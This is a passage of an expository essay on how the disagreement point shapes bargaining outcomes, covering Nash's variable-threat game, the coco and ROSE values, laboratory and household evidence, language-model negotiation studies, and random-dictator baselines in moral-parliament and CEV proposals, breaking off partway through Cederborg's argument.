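The argument for security levels is that they require no forecast of anyone's behaviour. A party that knows nothing about its opponent still knows what it can guarantee itself, and it would be irrational to accept a deal worth less. That is a good reason to treat the security level as a floor, but a weaker reason to measure gains from it, because the two parties can't both receive their security levels at once here. A gets −1 when A holds and B attacks, while B gets −4 when A attacks and B holds.

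### Nash's variable-threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to situations where threats matter. Instead of taking the disagreement point as given, he derived it from the threats that rational bargainers would choose. The game has two stages:

1. Each party announces what it will do if there is no deal, and binds itself to do it.
2. The parties bargain, with the payoffs from those two actions as the disagreement point.

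In Nash's model of the second stage, the two parties make take-it-or-leave-it demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, so Nash added a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that lead to agreement approach the Nash solution.

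The parties can therefore work out in advance what split each pair of threats would lead to. In the hold-or-attack game, the splits are:

| | B threatens to hold | B threatens to attack |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens to hold | 5–5 | 4–6 |
| A threatens to attack | 8–2 | 7–3 |

We need a pair of threats that neither party wants to change. If B threatens to hold, A gets 8 by threatening to attack and 5 otherwise. If B threatens to attack, A gets 7 by threatening to attack and 4 otherwise. So A threatens to attack either way. B does too, because threatening to attack gets it 3 instead of 2 if A threatens to attack, and 6 instead of 5 otherwise. The threat point is therefore (−2, −6), which gives A 7 and B 3.

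The formula for dividing a fixed sum explains these numbers. If carrying out a threat would make its maker lose c units and the other side lose h, the threat moves (h − c)/2 units to its maker. A's threat moves (7 − 1)/2 = 3 units to A, and B's moves (4 − 2)/2 = 1 unit to B, so the split changes from 5–5 to 7–3. A has more influence because it can do more damage while losing less itself. B ends up with less than 5 but still benefits from making its threat, because without it B would get only 2.

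In this first stage, anything that improves the split for one party worsens it for the other. All the equilibria have the same value, as in any two-player zero-sum game, so Nash's theory predicts a single agreement even if several pairs of threats lead to it.

The weak point is the assumption that threats are binding. If the talks failed, each party would rather hold than attack, whatever the other did. If neither can commit itself, each can expect the other to hold, so the baseline returns to (3, 3) and the split is equal. A therefore gains 2 units from being able to promise something it would not want to do. The theory applies only where the parties can make such promises binding, for instance through a contract, an automatic system or a reputation they can't risk losing. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's solution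 a firmer foundation. They also extend it to repeated games with contracts, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game.

A deal based on the threat point can leave a player worse off than if there had been no negotiations. In the hold-or-attack game, B gets 3, the same as if both sides had held, so A gets the whole improvement of 4. If the deal were worth 9 instead of 10, A would get 6.5 and B would get 2.5, which is less than B would get if both held. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* contains a game in which this happens. Both players would get 3 in equilibrium, but one can make a threat that, if carried out, would lower its own payoff by 1 and leave the other with −3. The Nash solution based on the threat point gives the threatened player 2.5 and the other 4.75.

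An arbitrator could rule out such results by using the equilibrium as the Pareto baseline. This would guarantee B at least 3, but would not change the 7–3 split of the original 10. Another approach, the safe Pareto improvement, leaves each side's bargaining position alone and tries to reduce the damage if threats are carried out.

### The coco value

If the parties can pay each other money and each values every extra dollar equally, variable threats lead to the same result under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call this common result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a formula for it. The formula splits every pair of payoffs (a, b) into two parts:

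(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The first part is the same for both players. The second part is a contest in which one player gains what the other loses. The coco value adds the largest available common part to the value of the contest, which is the amount the first player can guarantee by playing for relative advantage.

In the hold-or-attack game, the largest total payoff is the deal's 10, so each side starts with 5. Half the difference between A's payoff and B's is 0 if both hold, 3 if only A attacks, −1 if only B attacks and 2 if both attack. A tries to make this number large and B tries to make it small, so both attack and the value of the contest is 2. The coco value therefore gives A 5 + 2 = 7 and B 5 − 2 = 3, the same split as before.

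In Kalai and Kalai's own, more peaceful example, two hot-dog vendors each choose every day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal they both go there and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first vendor went to the beach and the second to the airport. An equal split would give each $340. The first vendor's advantage in the contest is $100, which is added to its share and subtracted from the second's, so the coco value is $440 and $240. To reach that division, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, which earns $80 at the airport.

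In this example, the threats are the same as the equilibrium. Going to the beach is both the most damaging thing each vendor can do to the other and the most profitable, so nobody gains by threatening something they would not do anyway. The baseline is a problem only in games like hold-or-attack, where the threats differ from the equilibrium.

In Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, the smallest example has only one player with a choice. That player can do nothing, so that both get $0, or lose $1 to give the other $3. The coco value has the first player make the sacrifice and receive $2 in return, which leaves each with $1. Both papers present the value mainly as something an arbitrator could recommend, and they support it with five axioms:

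- The players' values add up to the largest possible total.
- If one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell of the table, that player's value is larger.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A new strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Giving a player an additional strategy never lowers that player's value.

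Kalai and Kalai defend the last axiom on the grounds that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because this helps to maximise the total. This makes sense for a vendor who knows of another good pitch. But a weapon is also an additional strategy, and revealing one doesn't increase the total. The axiom alone would allow a player to gain nothing from owning a weapon. Together with the other four, though, it leads to a formula under which A's attack is worth 3.

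The formula requires binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. It works only for two players, because with three or more there is no single contest between opposing interests. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a formula and axioms for any number of players who can threaten one another. For two players, their formula gives the coco value.

### The ROSE value

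Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, looked for a rule that does not reward threats in this way. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains why the coco value's extension to more than two players rewards them. Each player's payoff depends on imaginary contests in which the players split into two coalitions, and each coalition maximises its own utility minus the other's. In such a contest, destroying a unit of the opponents' utility is worth as much as gaining one, even if the destruction has no other use.

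Unlike the coco value, Diffractor's alternative, the ROSE value, gives the same payoffs in any game after the players are given buttons that destroy utility, even if one player's button is powerful and another's does nothing. If we treat the two attacks in hold-or-attack as such buttons, we can ignore them. The two sides are then in identical positions, so they should split the 10 equally.

It is hard to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that Alice values at $2, and he can either give it to her or throw it away. Throwing it away would gain him nothing and only deprive Alice of the bread, so under the ROSE value this counts much like pressing the button, and Alice pays Bob about a cent. With "no sale" as the disagreement point, the Nash solution sets the price at $1. Most people would say that Bob is entitled to keep his bread until somebody pays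 for it, and that a rule that prevents bakers from recovering their costs goes too far.

Part of the problem is that the bargaining starts too late. If the ingredients cost $1 and Bob phones Alice before he bakes, he saves a dollar by not baking, so refusing no longer just hurts Alice without benefiting him. Alice then has to pay more than $1. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that she will want the bread, she can promise to pay $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does. Sellers can therefore still recover their costs under a rule that disregards pointless refusals, as long as the parties agree before the seller has spent the money.

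The cent also follows from assuming continuity, which means that a tiny change in the game should not cause a jump in the payoffs. If throwing the loaf away took Bob a little effort, it would clearly be a harmful act that also left him worse off, and he should get nothing extra for being able to do it. By continuity, he should not get much more when it takes no effort. Dropping the assumption would allow a normal price for bread, but then a trivial difference in effort could decide whether Bob gets a dollar or a cent.

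The ROSE value has two further weaknesses. In a pure bargaining game, it may allow several outcomes where the coco value picks one, so the parties could still fight over which one to choose. It also does not stop conditional threats, the most common kind in real life, in which a player commits to doing harm only if the other side fails to comply.

### Bargains without communication

Treutlein models agents that are too far apart in a very large universe to communicate or affect one another. If an agent reasons much as others do, its decision to help with their goals is evidence that they will help with its own, so they may all gain from pursuing a compromise. But they never negotiate, so the disagreement point has to be a hypothetical outcome rather than the result of failed talks.

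The natural baseline is the equilibrium in which each agent pursues its own goals. Treutlein also considers the threat point, but argues against it because it assumes that agents can commit to actions they would not want to take, and because it may produce agreement by coercion, which rational agents should refuse to give in to. So if an opponent commits to a threat, the agent should not measure its gains from the threatened outcome.

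But the model does not rule out the threat point. In Treutlein's equilibrium concept, each agent takes the action that is best given what taking it implies about the others' actions. The agreement based on the threat point meets this condition, even when it leaves somebody worse off than in the equilibrium without cooperation. So agents with coherent beliefs could all accept it, and rejecting it requires a further argument.

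The equilibrium has a separate problem when there are more than two agents. In one of Treutlein's examples, agents 1 and 2 choose among three options, and agent 3's best choice never changes.

| What agents 1 and 2 do | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Both pursue a goal they share | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Both choose a compromise that also helps agent 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

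The equilibrium is the first row. With that row as the baseline, the Nash solution picks the last row, in which everybody gains. But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating with each other and ignoring agent 3, so they have no reason to accept 6. Agent 3's 15 depended on the other two failing to cooperate. Using the equilibrium as the baseline treats having no deals at all as the alternative, but agent 3's realistic alternative is a deal that leaves it out.

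Treutlein suggests another disagreement point that involves no threats. Each agent's baseline is the best payoff it can get if the others form the coalitions and efficient compromises that are worst for it. In the example this is (5, 5, 5), so agent 3 can no longer claim 15. Treutlein expects this baseline to lead to stable agreements, but in this example it does not. In the Nash solution from (5, 5, 5), agents 1 and 2 divide their efforts equally between the last two rows, which gives payoffs of (7, 7, 11), but those two agents could still get 8 each without agent 3.

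### How to tell whether a baseline rewards harm

We can test any of these baselines by giving one party a new action that hurts somebody else and also leaves that party worse off, whatever the others do, and then recalculating the agreement. If the party's share rises, the baseline rewards the ability to harm others.

In the hold-or-attack game, we can start with a version in which only B can attack and then give A its attack.

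| Baseline | A's share without the attack | A's share with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5 | 5 |
| Security levels | 3 | 6.5 |
| Threat point or coco value | 4 | 7 |

The equilibrium baseline passes because nobody would use an action that always makes them worse off. The threat point fails because it rewards A for having the new attack. The security-level baseline rewards A even more, although it sounds purely defensive. The attack lowers what B can guarantee itself from 3 to −4, and A gets half of that difference. The threat point rewards A less because it deducts the 1 unit that A would lose by attacking, which the security levels leave out.

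A baseline that fails the test can waste resources even if nobody ever attacks. Under the threat point, A would spend up to 3 units to acquire the attack, and B would then spend up to 1 unit to acquire its own if it did not already have one. This spending adds nothing to the 10 units they are dividing, so together they end up with less than if neither could arm.

The impasse payoff can also fail the test. Suppose a firm and its workers are negotiating over 10 units a week, and neither side gets any of it until they settle. If they are equally patient, they would split it equally. If the workers can strike during the talks, losing 2 a week themselves and making the firm lose 6, their share rises to (10 − 2 + 6)/2 = 7. Yet many people think workers should have this power, especially if the firm was stronger to begin with. The test shows that part of a share comes from the ability to do harm,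 but whether that makes the share unjust is a separate moral question.

The test also misses harm that benefits whoever causes it. The second village at the lake gains from its bigger boats even without a deal, so buying them is not a threat, and an equilibrium baseline uses the resulting forecast without adjustment.

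## How far real bargains follow the baseline

When two parties divide a fixed sum, the standard rules predict that a party whose disagreement payoff rises by £1 will get 50p more in the deal. Economists have tested this with students who divide small sums, and have looked for a similar effect in how married couples spend. Real bargains move with the baseline, but in most of the laboratory experiments they move less than the theory predicts.

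### Dividing £10 in the laboratory

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money under two procedures. In Nash's demand game, both people name an amount once, at the same time, and get only their disagreement payoffs if the two amounts total more than the sum. In free bargaining, either person can make or accept offers until time runs out. Opponents and disagreement payoffs changed from round to round, and the disagreement payoffs ranged from 5 to 45 per cent of the sum. Each person knew both disagreement payoffs.

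In the demand game, an extra £1 of disagreement payoff raised a subject's demand by about 20p, and an extra £1 for the opponent lowered the subject's demand by slightly less. In free bargaining, both effects were about 30p. The theory predicts 50p in every case, so subjects responded about half as much as predicted. This held in both early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

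One possible reason is that people ignore an advantage they got by luck. To test this, Anbarci and Feltovich ran a second experiment in which subjects earned their fallbacks (*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, 2017). They recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students. Before each bargain, the subjects spent five minutes using a key to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback. One person in each pair got shorter strings and so usually ended up with the better fallback. The pair then had £10 to divide. In 105 of the 440 bargains, one person's fallback was above £5, so an equal split would have given that person less than their fallback.

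In free bargaining, the better-placed person had an average fallback of £4.30 and the other had £2.59. According to the theory, the deals should have preserved that gap of £1.71. The agreements averaged £5.60 and £4.39, a gap of £1.21. In the demand game, the gap between the fallbacks was £1.80, but the gap in the agreements was £0.67.

The next table gives the combined response, which is the effect of a subject's own fallback on their demand plus the absolute value of the effect of the opponent's fallback. The theory predicts a combined response of 1. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

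| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.89) |
| Free bargaining | 0.67 (0.40 to 0.94) | 0.82 (0.63 to 1.01) |

Only the last figure is compatible with a full response. Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that these subjects came close to exploiting their position fully, but the interval goes down to 0.63, so the subjects may have fallen well short.

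The same paper calculates comparable figures from a 2007 experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull, who used eleven different pairs of disagreement payoffs in a variant of the demand game. The combined response in that experiment was between 0.71 and 0.78. So the size of the shortfall varies a lot with the procedure, but its direction is consistent.

The stakes in the Aberdeen experiment were small, with subjects earning £13 to £19 on average for about an hour and a half. They also knew exactly what they would get without a deal, whereas the two villages at the lake would first have to agree on a forecast. People with a livelihood at stake might press their advantage harder, and people who don't know each other's fallbacks might exaggerate their own. These experiments don't measure how much either would change the result.

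### Why people respond too little

Unequal bargaining skill doesn't explain the gap. Suppose A is the better negotiator and gets a fraction θ of the surplus instead of half. A's payoff is then

uA = dA + θ(S − dA − dB).

Raising dA by £1 raises A's payoff by 1 − θ, and raising dB by £1 lowers it by θ. The combined response, which adds the sizes of the two effects, should therefore be 1 whatever θ is. Risk aversion doesn't explain a combined response below 1 either, because the usual ways of modelling it leave the response at 1 or raise it.

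In their first paper, Anbarci and Feltovich found that they could explain their main results with a simple model in which bargainers also care about what the other person gets. In the second, they left open whether the cause is this preference about the other person's share or the pull of an equal split as a focal point, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the other to expect it.

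The second experiment gives some support to focal points. When neither fallback was above £5, equal splits made up 54 per cent of the agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent in free bargaining. When one was above £5, those shares fell to 5 and 8 per cent. A general concern for the other person should not disappear so suddenly when a fallback passes the halfway mark. The demand game also had the weakest response, as we would expect if people settle on an obvious number when they cannot exchange offers.

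Güth and colleagues found something similar in 2001, in an experiment that Anbarci and Feltovich describe. One person could demand either 85 per cent of the money or a smaller share, which was 45, 50 or 55 per cent depending on the version. People were much less likely to demand 85 per cent when the alternative was exactly half. If they had only been weighing their own money against the other person's, the share of people demanding 85 per cent in the 50 per cent version should have been between the shares in the other two.

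Equal splits can even leave people with less money than their fallback. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one person in each pair could get roughly 80 per cent of the money without any deal, yet many pairs split it equally. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, so some of the favoured subjects may have preferred losing money to looking greedy. Measured in money, those deals were not Pareto improvements on the disagreement point, though they may have been when judged by the subjects' own preferences.

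In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer gave some subjects the better bargaining position as a reward for winning a game of skill, and told some that using it was acceptable. Subjects exploited their position only when they had both won it and been told they could use it, and the instructions had a larger effect than the game. Even then, the favoured subjects got less on average than their disagreement payoff. An arbitrator's remarks about what the parties are entitled to may similarly change how hard they press an advantage.

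This evidence doesn't show which baseline is fair. The subjects may have chosen equal splits because they thought the fallbacks were morally irrelevant, or because half is the easiest number to agree on. An arbitrator who wanted to copy ordinary bargaining would have to move the agreement by less than the rules prescribe. But the behaviour of students in Aberdeen gives no reason to do that to an arbitrator who thinks it is right to measure each party's gains from a disagreement point.

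### Outside options

The experiments above concern payoffs that the procedure imposes when time runs out or the parties' demands are incompatible. An outside option should only set a floor under a party's share. The experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported this over the older practice of using the option as the disagreement point.

However, this result is hard to distinguish from a tendency to split equally. Two equally patient people would reach the deals the theory predicts, without any strategic analysis, if they split equally unless one of them had a better option elsewhere, and then gave that person just enough to stay.

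Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options along with several other features of the bargaining. They set each of five features at one of two values:

- how much delay reduced the money
- how likely the talks were to break down
- how good the second mover's outside option was
- whether a party could opt out alone
- who made the first demand

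This gave 32 versions of the game and 16 distinct predictions. The exact predictions mostly failed, and the pairs often wasted some of the money. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this.

Still, behaviour tended to change in the predicted direction. Anbarci and Feltovich found changes of between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted size, depending on the player and on whether one looks at demands or payoffs. Those percentages cover all five features together, so we can't read them as the effect of outside options alone.

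### What a better fallback is worth when talks fail

A better fallback can still be valuable when it has little effect on the terms people agree to, because people often fail to agree. In the Aberdeen experiment, 38 per cent of pairs in the demand game and 20 per cent in free bargaining received their disagreement payoffs. In those cases, someone whose fallback rises by £1 gets the whole pound.

An extra £1 of fallback brought a subject about 22p when the demand game ended in agreement and the full £1 when it didn't. If the agreement rate stays at 62%, the extra £1 is worth 0.38 × £1 + 0.62 × 22p, or about 52p, on average. The corresponding figure for free bargaining is 42p. Both are close to the theoretical prediction of 50p, though for a different reason.

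By the same calculation, damaging the opponent's fallback is worth less. When the opponent's fallback was £1 lower, a subject gained about 18p in the demand-game agreements and 33p in free bargaining, but nothing if the talks failed, so the expected gains are about 11p and 26p. Improving one's own fallback and worsening the opponent's are equally valuable under the standard rules, which assume that the parties always agree, but improving one's own is worth more when talks can fail. These estimates are rough, and they provide little evidence about how people react to threats, because nobody in the experiment could damage an opponent's fallback.

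How a party got its fallback may also matter. Experimental evidence suggests that buyers become less considerate towards a seller who invests in an outside option only to bargain harder. A party that improves its fallback too openly might therefore lose some of the advantage it gained.

With more than two parties, the effect of a better disagreement payoff can depend on the voting rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, analyse talks that may break down after any round without an agreement. A party's expected payoff always rises with its disagreement payoff if everyone must consent, but a higher disagreement payoff can hurt the party if a majority is enough. Suppose A needs one more vote, and a breakdown would give B 1 unit and C 4. B will settle for less than C, so A has a reason to make a deal with B and leave C out.

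### Married couples and child benefit

Marriage offers evidence from outside the laboratory, with larger stakes and longer relationships. In the traditional economic model, a family pools its income and acts as if it had a single set of preferences, so it spends an extra pound the same way whoever receives it. Bargaining models instead treat the husband and wife as separate parties with a disagreement point. Economists of the family often call this the "threat point", even when neither spouse threatens anything.

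According to the encyclopedia article *Family Bargaining*, Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown (1980) and Marjorie McElroy and Mary Horney (1981) assumed that spouses who can't agree would divorce. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, proposed that the couple would stay married but stop cooperating, with each spouse looking after the things that traditional gender roles assign to them.

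Who gains when the state pays a child allowance to the mother instead of the father depends on whether the baseline is divorce or a marriage without cooperation. Suppose cooperation gives a couple 100 units to divide, the allowance is worth 10, and the children would live with their mother after a divorce. She would receive the allowance after a divorce either way, so changing who gets it during the marriage doesn't change either divorce payoff. But if the couple stayed together without cooperating, whoever received the allowance would control it. The table uses invented payoffs and divides the gains equally.

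| Disagreement point | Who receives the allowance | Payoffs without a deal (mother, father) | Payoffs with a deal (mother, father) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | Father | 30, 40 | 45, 55 |
| Divorce | Mother | 30, 40 | 45, 55 |
| Non-cooperation | Father | 30, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Non-cooperation | Mother | 40, 40 | 50, 50 |

With divorce as the baseline, the reform changes nothing, as in Lundberg and Pollak's model. With non-cooperation as the baseline, the mother gains the full 10 units, because her fallback rises by 10 and her husband's falls by 10. Lundberg and Pollak say only that the reform *can* have an effect in this case. A husband who would have gone on giving his wife housekeeping money could cut it by the amount of the allowance, leaving both fallbacks unchanged.

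The law helps determine which baseline applies. Lundberg and Pollak note that if divorce requires the consent of both spouses, a failure to agree leads to an uncooperative marriage unless both want to leave. If one spouse can end the marriage alone, divorce becomes a more plausible fallback for that spouse. So a change in divorce law could alter the effect of a child allowance even if the allowance stays the same.

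Britain made a reform of this kind in the late 1970s, when it transferred a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives. Families had not chosen who would receive the money, so economists could treat the change as a natural experiment. In the Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the time of the reform. Later work with household-level data on a wide range of goods again suggested that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shift, so a general change in fashion or in women's position at work is a less likely explanation.

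This is good evidence against income pooling. It is also a problem for the view that divorce is the only relevant baseline, since on that view the reform should have had no effect on existing marriages. It is weaker evidence that couples were following a bargaining rule. Mothers may have spent more on their children without negotiating, simply because the money now reached them first. Nobody observed what each spouse would have got without cooperation, so we can't compare the change in spending with the predicted half.

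Lundberg and Pollak (1996), in *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage*, report that income controlled by husbands and income controlled by wives have different effects on family behaviour. But unearned income, including allowances, is a small part of most budgets. Pollak argues that the literature has paid it too much attention because it is so useful for testing the pooling model. Wages and each spouse's productivity at housework and childcare may matter more for bargaining power, but their effects are harder to isolate because couples choose how much of each kind of work to do.

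### AI negotiators

There is no comparable body of evidence on how closely AI agents' bargains follow the disagreement point. Researchers have started to study bargaining between language models, but a study helps answer this question only if it varies what each model gets without a deal and records the resulting deals.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares negotiations in which each round of delay cut the value of a deal by 10 per cent with negotiations in which delay did not reduce it. Language models bargained over supply contracts for up to ten rounds, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers recorded the buyer's share, the number of rounds and how efficient the contracts were. Because the disagreement payoffs stayed at zero throughout, this comparison measures the effect of delay but does not test whether bargains change with the baseline.

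*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language agents in realistic negotiations, defines each party's walk-away payoff as the value of its best alternative to a deal. A rational negotiator should reject any deal worth less, so researchers can check whether a model does. But a model could pass this check and still ignore its walk-away payoff whenever the deal is worth more. Suppose a model always proposed an equal split unless that would leave it worse off than walking away. It would never sign a deal worth less than its walk-away payoff, but its combined response would be zero in most negotiations.

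To measure how much a bargain responds to a party's fallback, researchers would have to repeat the same negotiation with only that fallback changed. This is easier with language models than with people, because a model can start each negotiation without any memory of the last one. The human figures are a poor substitute for such a test because they depend heavily on the procedure and on a habit of splitting things equally. A model may have learned that habit, the textbook formula, or some of both from human writing.

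## Using a random dictator as the baseline

When a wage negotiation or a marriage breaks down, what happens next can serve as the disagreement point. Other bargains are imaginary. A person torn between several moral theories might ask what compromise their supporters would reach. An AI system might work out what billions of people would agree to if they could all negotiate, and then do it. In both cases there are no real talks to break down, so whoever designs the procedure has to invent a disagreement point.

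One popular choice is the random dictator baseline, the lottery in Dalrymple's proposal. If party j wins with probability pj and would then choose outcome xj, party i's disagreement payoff is

di = p1 ui(x1) + p2 ui(x2) + … + pn ui(xn).

We can calculate the random dictator baseline using only the parties' preferences and their chances of winning, without forecasting how they would behave after a quarrel.

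### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, used this lottery in a proposal for anyone who doesn't know which moral theory is right. They should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable they think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Bostrom, who was working on the idea with Toby Ord, called it a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

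With ordinary majority voting, 51 of 100 delegates could ignore all the others if they represented the same theory. Bostrom therefore adds an "extra trick", which is that the delegates believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Without any deals, each delegate would vote for its own theory's favourite option. The delegates would then expect each option to have the same chance of winning as if one of them, drawn at random, made the decision. This random dictator is therefore their disagreement point.

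Suppose 51 delegates most want an outcome with payoffs (1, 0), the other 49 most want (0, 1), and a compromise would give (0.8, 0.8). Under majority rule, the 51 can take (1, 0). But if the delegates believe that a randomly drawn delegate will choose the outcome should the compromise fail, they compare the compromise with an expected (0.51, 0.49). Both sides then prefer the compromise, so all 100 vote for it and it wins.

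In Bostrom's example, a person thinks moral egoism is 90 per cent likely to be right and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, 10 per cent likely. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates can trade their influence on those issues for support on the few they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

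Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea more fully and tentatively recommend proportional chances voting. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each option then gets a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. One advantage they give is that this resists the "tyranny of the majority", in which a voting system keeps ignoring the same minority.

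In their example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that favours the pork pie, 30 per cent in one that favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent in one that favours lentil curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a theory that only forbids pork. If that theory's delegates voted for the linguine, the pie would have a 40 per cent chance, the linguine 50 per cent and the curry 10 per cent. But the theory that favours the pie is concerned only with human welfare, so one meal matters little by its standards. Its delegates could give up the pie in exchange for support on a more important motion.

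### From moral theories to people

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page from 2016, applies the parliament to disagreements between people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should eventually do. The AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act on the wishes they had in common.

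The parliament is attractive here because a small group can concentrate its influence on what it cares about most. Arbital's example is people who strongly oppose hurting animals. Most of humanity would probably gain little from hurting animals in a future with superintelligent AI, so even a small group of strong opponents should be able to prevent it without first seizing control of the AI.

If everyone has the same chance in the lottery, being rich or well armed doesn't improve anyone's odds. The baseline also passes the earlier test for whether it rewards harm. A party that won the lottery would not use a weapon if doing so left it worse off, so acquiring such a weapon doesn't change the baseline. This assumes that the party doesn't want the harm for its own sake.

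### Comparing it with other invented baselines

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament's votes with the Nash solution, using the person's credence in each theory as the exponent on its gain. They point out that talk of theories bargaining is only metaphorical, so a person can choose whichever disagreement point leads to sensible decisions. They suggest three:

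- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest payoff it could get from the available options. No single option need give all the theories those payoffs.
- The random dictator point gives each theory its expected payoff from a lottery weighted by credence.
- An exogenous point comes from outside the bargain, such as the result of doing nothing.

If there are only two options and the theories disagree about which is better, the anti-utopia and random dictator baselines lead to the same result. From the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is a lottery in which each theory's favourite has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. The random dictator point is already that lottery, and because it is Pareto efficient, the Nash solution leaves it unchanged.

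The choice of baseline can matter when there is a third option. In one of their examples, the payoffs are (1, 0) for the first theory's favourite, (0, 1) for the second's and (0.7, 0.7) for a compromise. From the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution picks the compromise if the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. From the random dictator point, that range shrinks to about 0.44 to 0.56. The more probable theory does better from this baseline because its credence counts twice, as the exponent in the Nash product and as the theory's chance of being chosen as dictator.

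The random dictator point has the advantage that options nobody wants don't affect it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker with four applications and two moral theories that agree on everything except whether animals matter.

| Application | If all sentient creatures matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
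| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker finds both theories equally likely and uses the lowest payoffs in the table (the anti-utopia point) as the baseline, the application for the rat experiments changes which project the Nash solution funds. It shouldn't, because neither theory favours the experiments. The application lowers the baseline from (10, 0) to (−50, 0), which moves the Nash solution from disease eradication to the cash transfers. The random dictator point is (15, 5) either way, because it depends only on each theory's favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest repairing the anti-utopia point by calculating it from only the Pareto-efficient options.

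*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes another baseline for decisions about money. An imaginary representative of each theory spends a share of the budget equal to the person's credence in that theory. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which new lives are good and one on which they are bad. Half her money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. Malaria nets are better than nothing on both theories, so representatives bargaining from this baseline would agree to spend all the money on nets. A lottery for control of the whole budget would give the same expected payoffs and the same deal.

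The lottery also works for decisions that can't be divided. In another of their cases, a person with one pile of bricks can protect the giraffes in one flooding mineshaft or the canaries in another. Splitting the bricks would kill all the animals, whereas a random dictator would save one group, so a literal split is a strange baseline.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take no firm position on the baseline, but they tentatively reject the bargaining approach as a whole. They prefer a version of the standard alternative, which puts the theories' ratings of each option on a common scale, weights them by credence and adds them up. One of their reasons is that bargaining gives different answers depending on how we group decisions. There is no obvious rule for how many decisions to combine. In their example, Jenny finds two theories equally likely and must choose whether to kill one person or let two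 die, and whether to donate to the homeless or to reducing the risk of human extinction. If she treats these as separate choices, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, she can follow each theory on the issue that matters more according to that theory.

### Cederborg's argument

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that the lottery could give almost complete power to a tiny group of people with hostile preferences. He makes things easy for the proposal by assuming that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly. The delegates hold a single vote on which AI system to build next, because with separate votes on separate issues the AI might end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The argument then goes as follows:

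1. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want them to suffer as much as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve it and are not saying so to get a better deal.
2. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. All the delegates must act as if those votes give it a small chance of winning.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
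4. The heretics' delegates would also prefer this, provided that the maximum punishment is bad enough for even a small chance of it to be worse than a large chance of the lesser one.
5. Most delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment.

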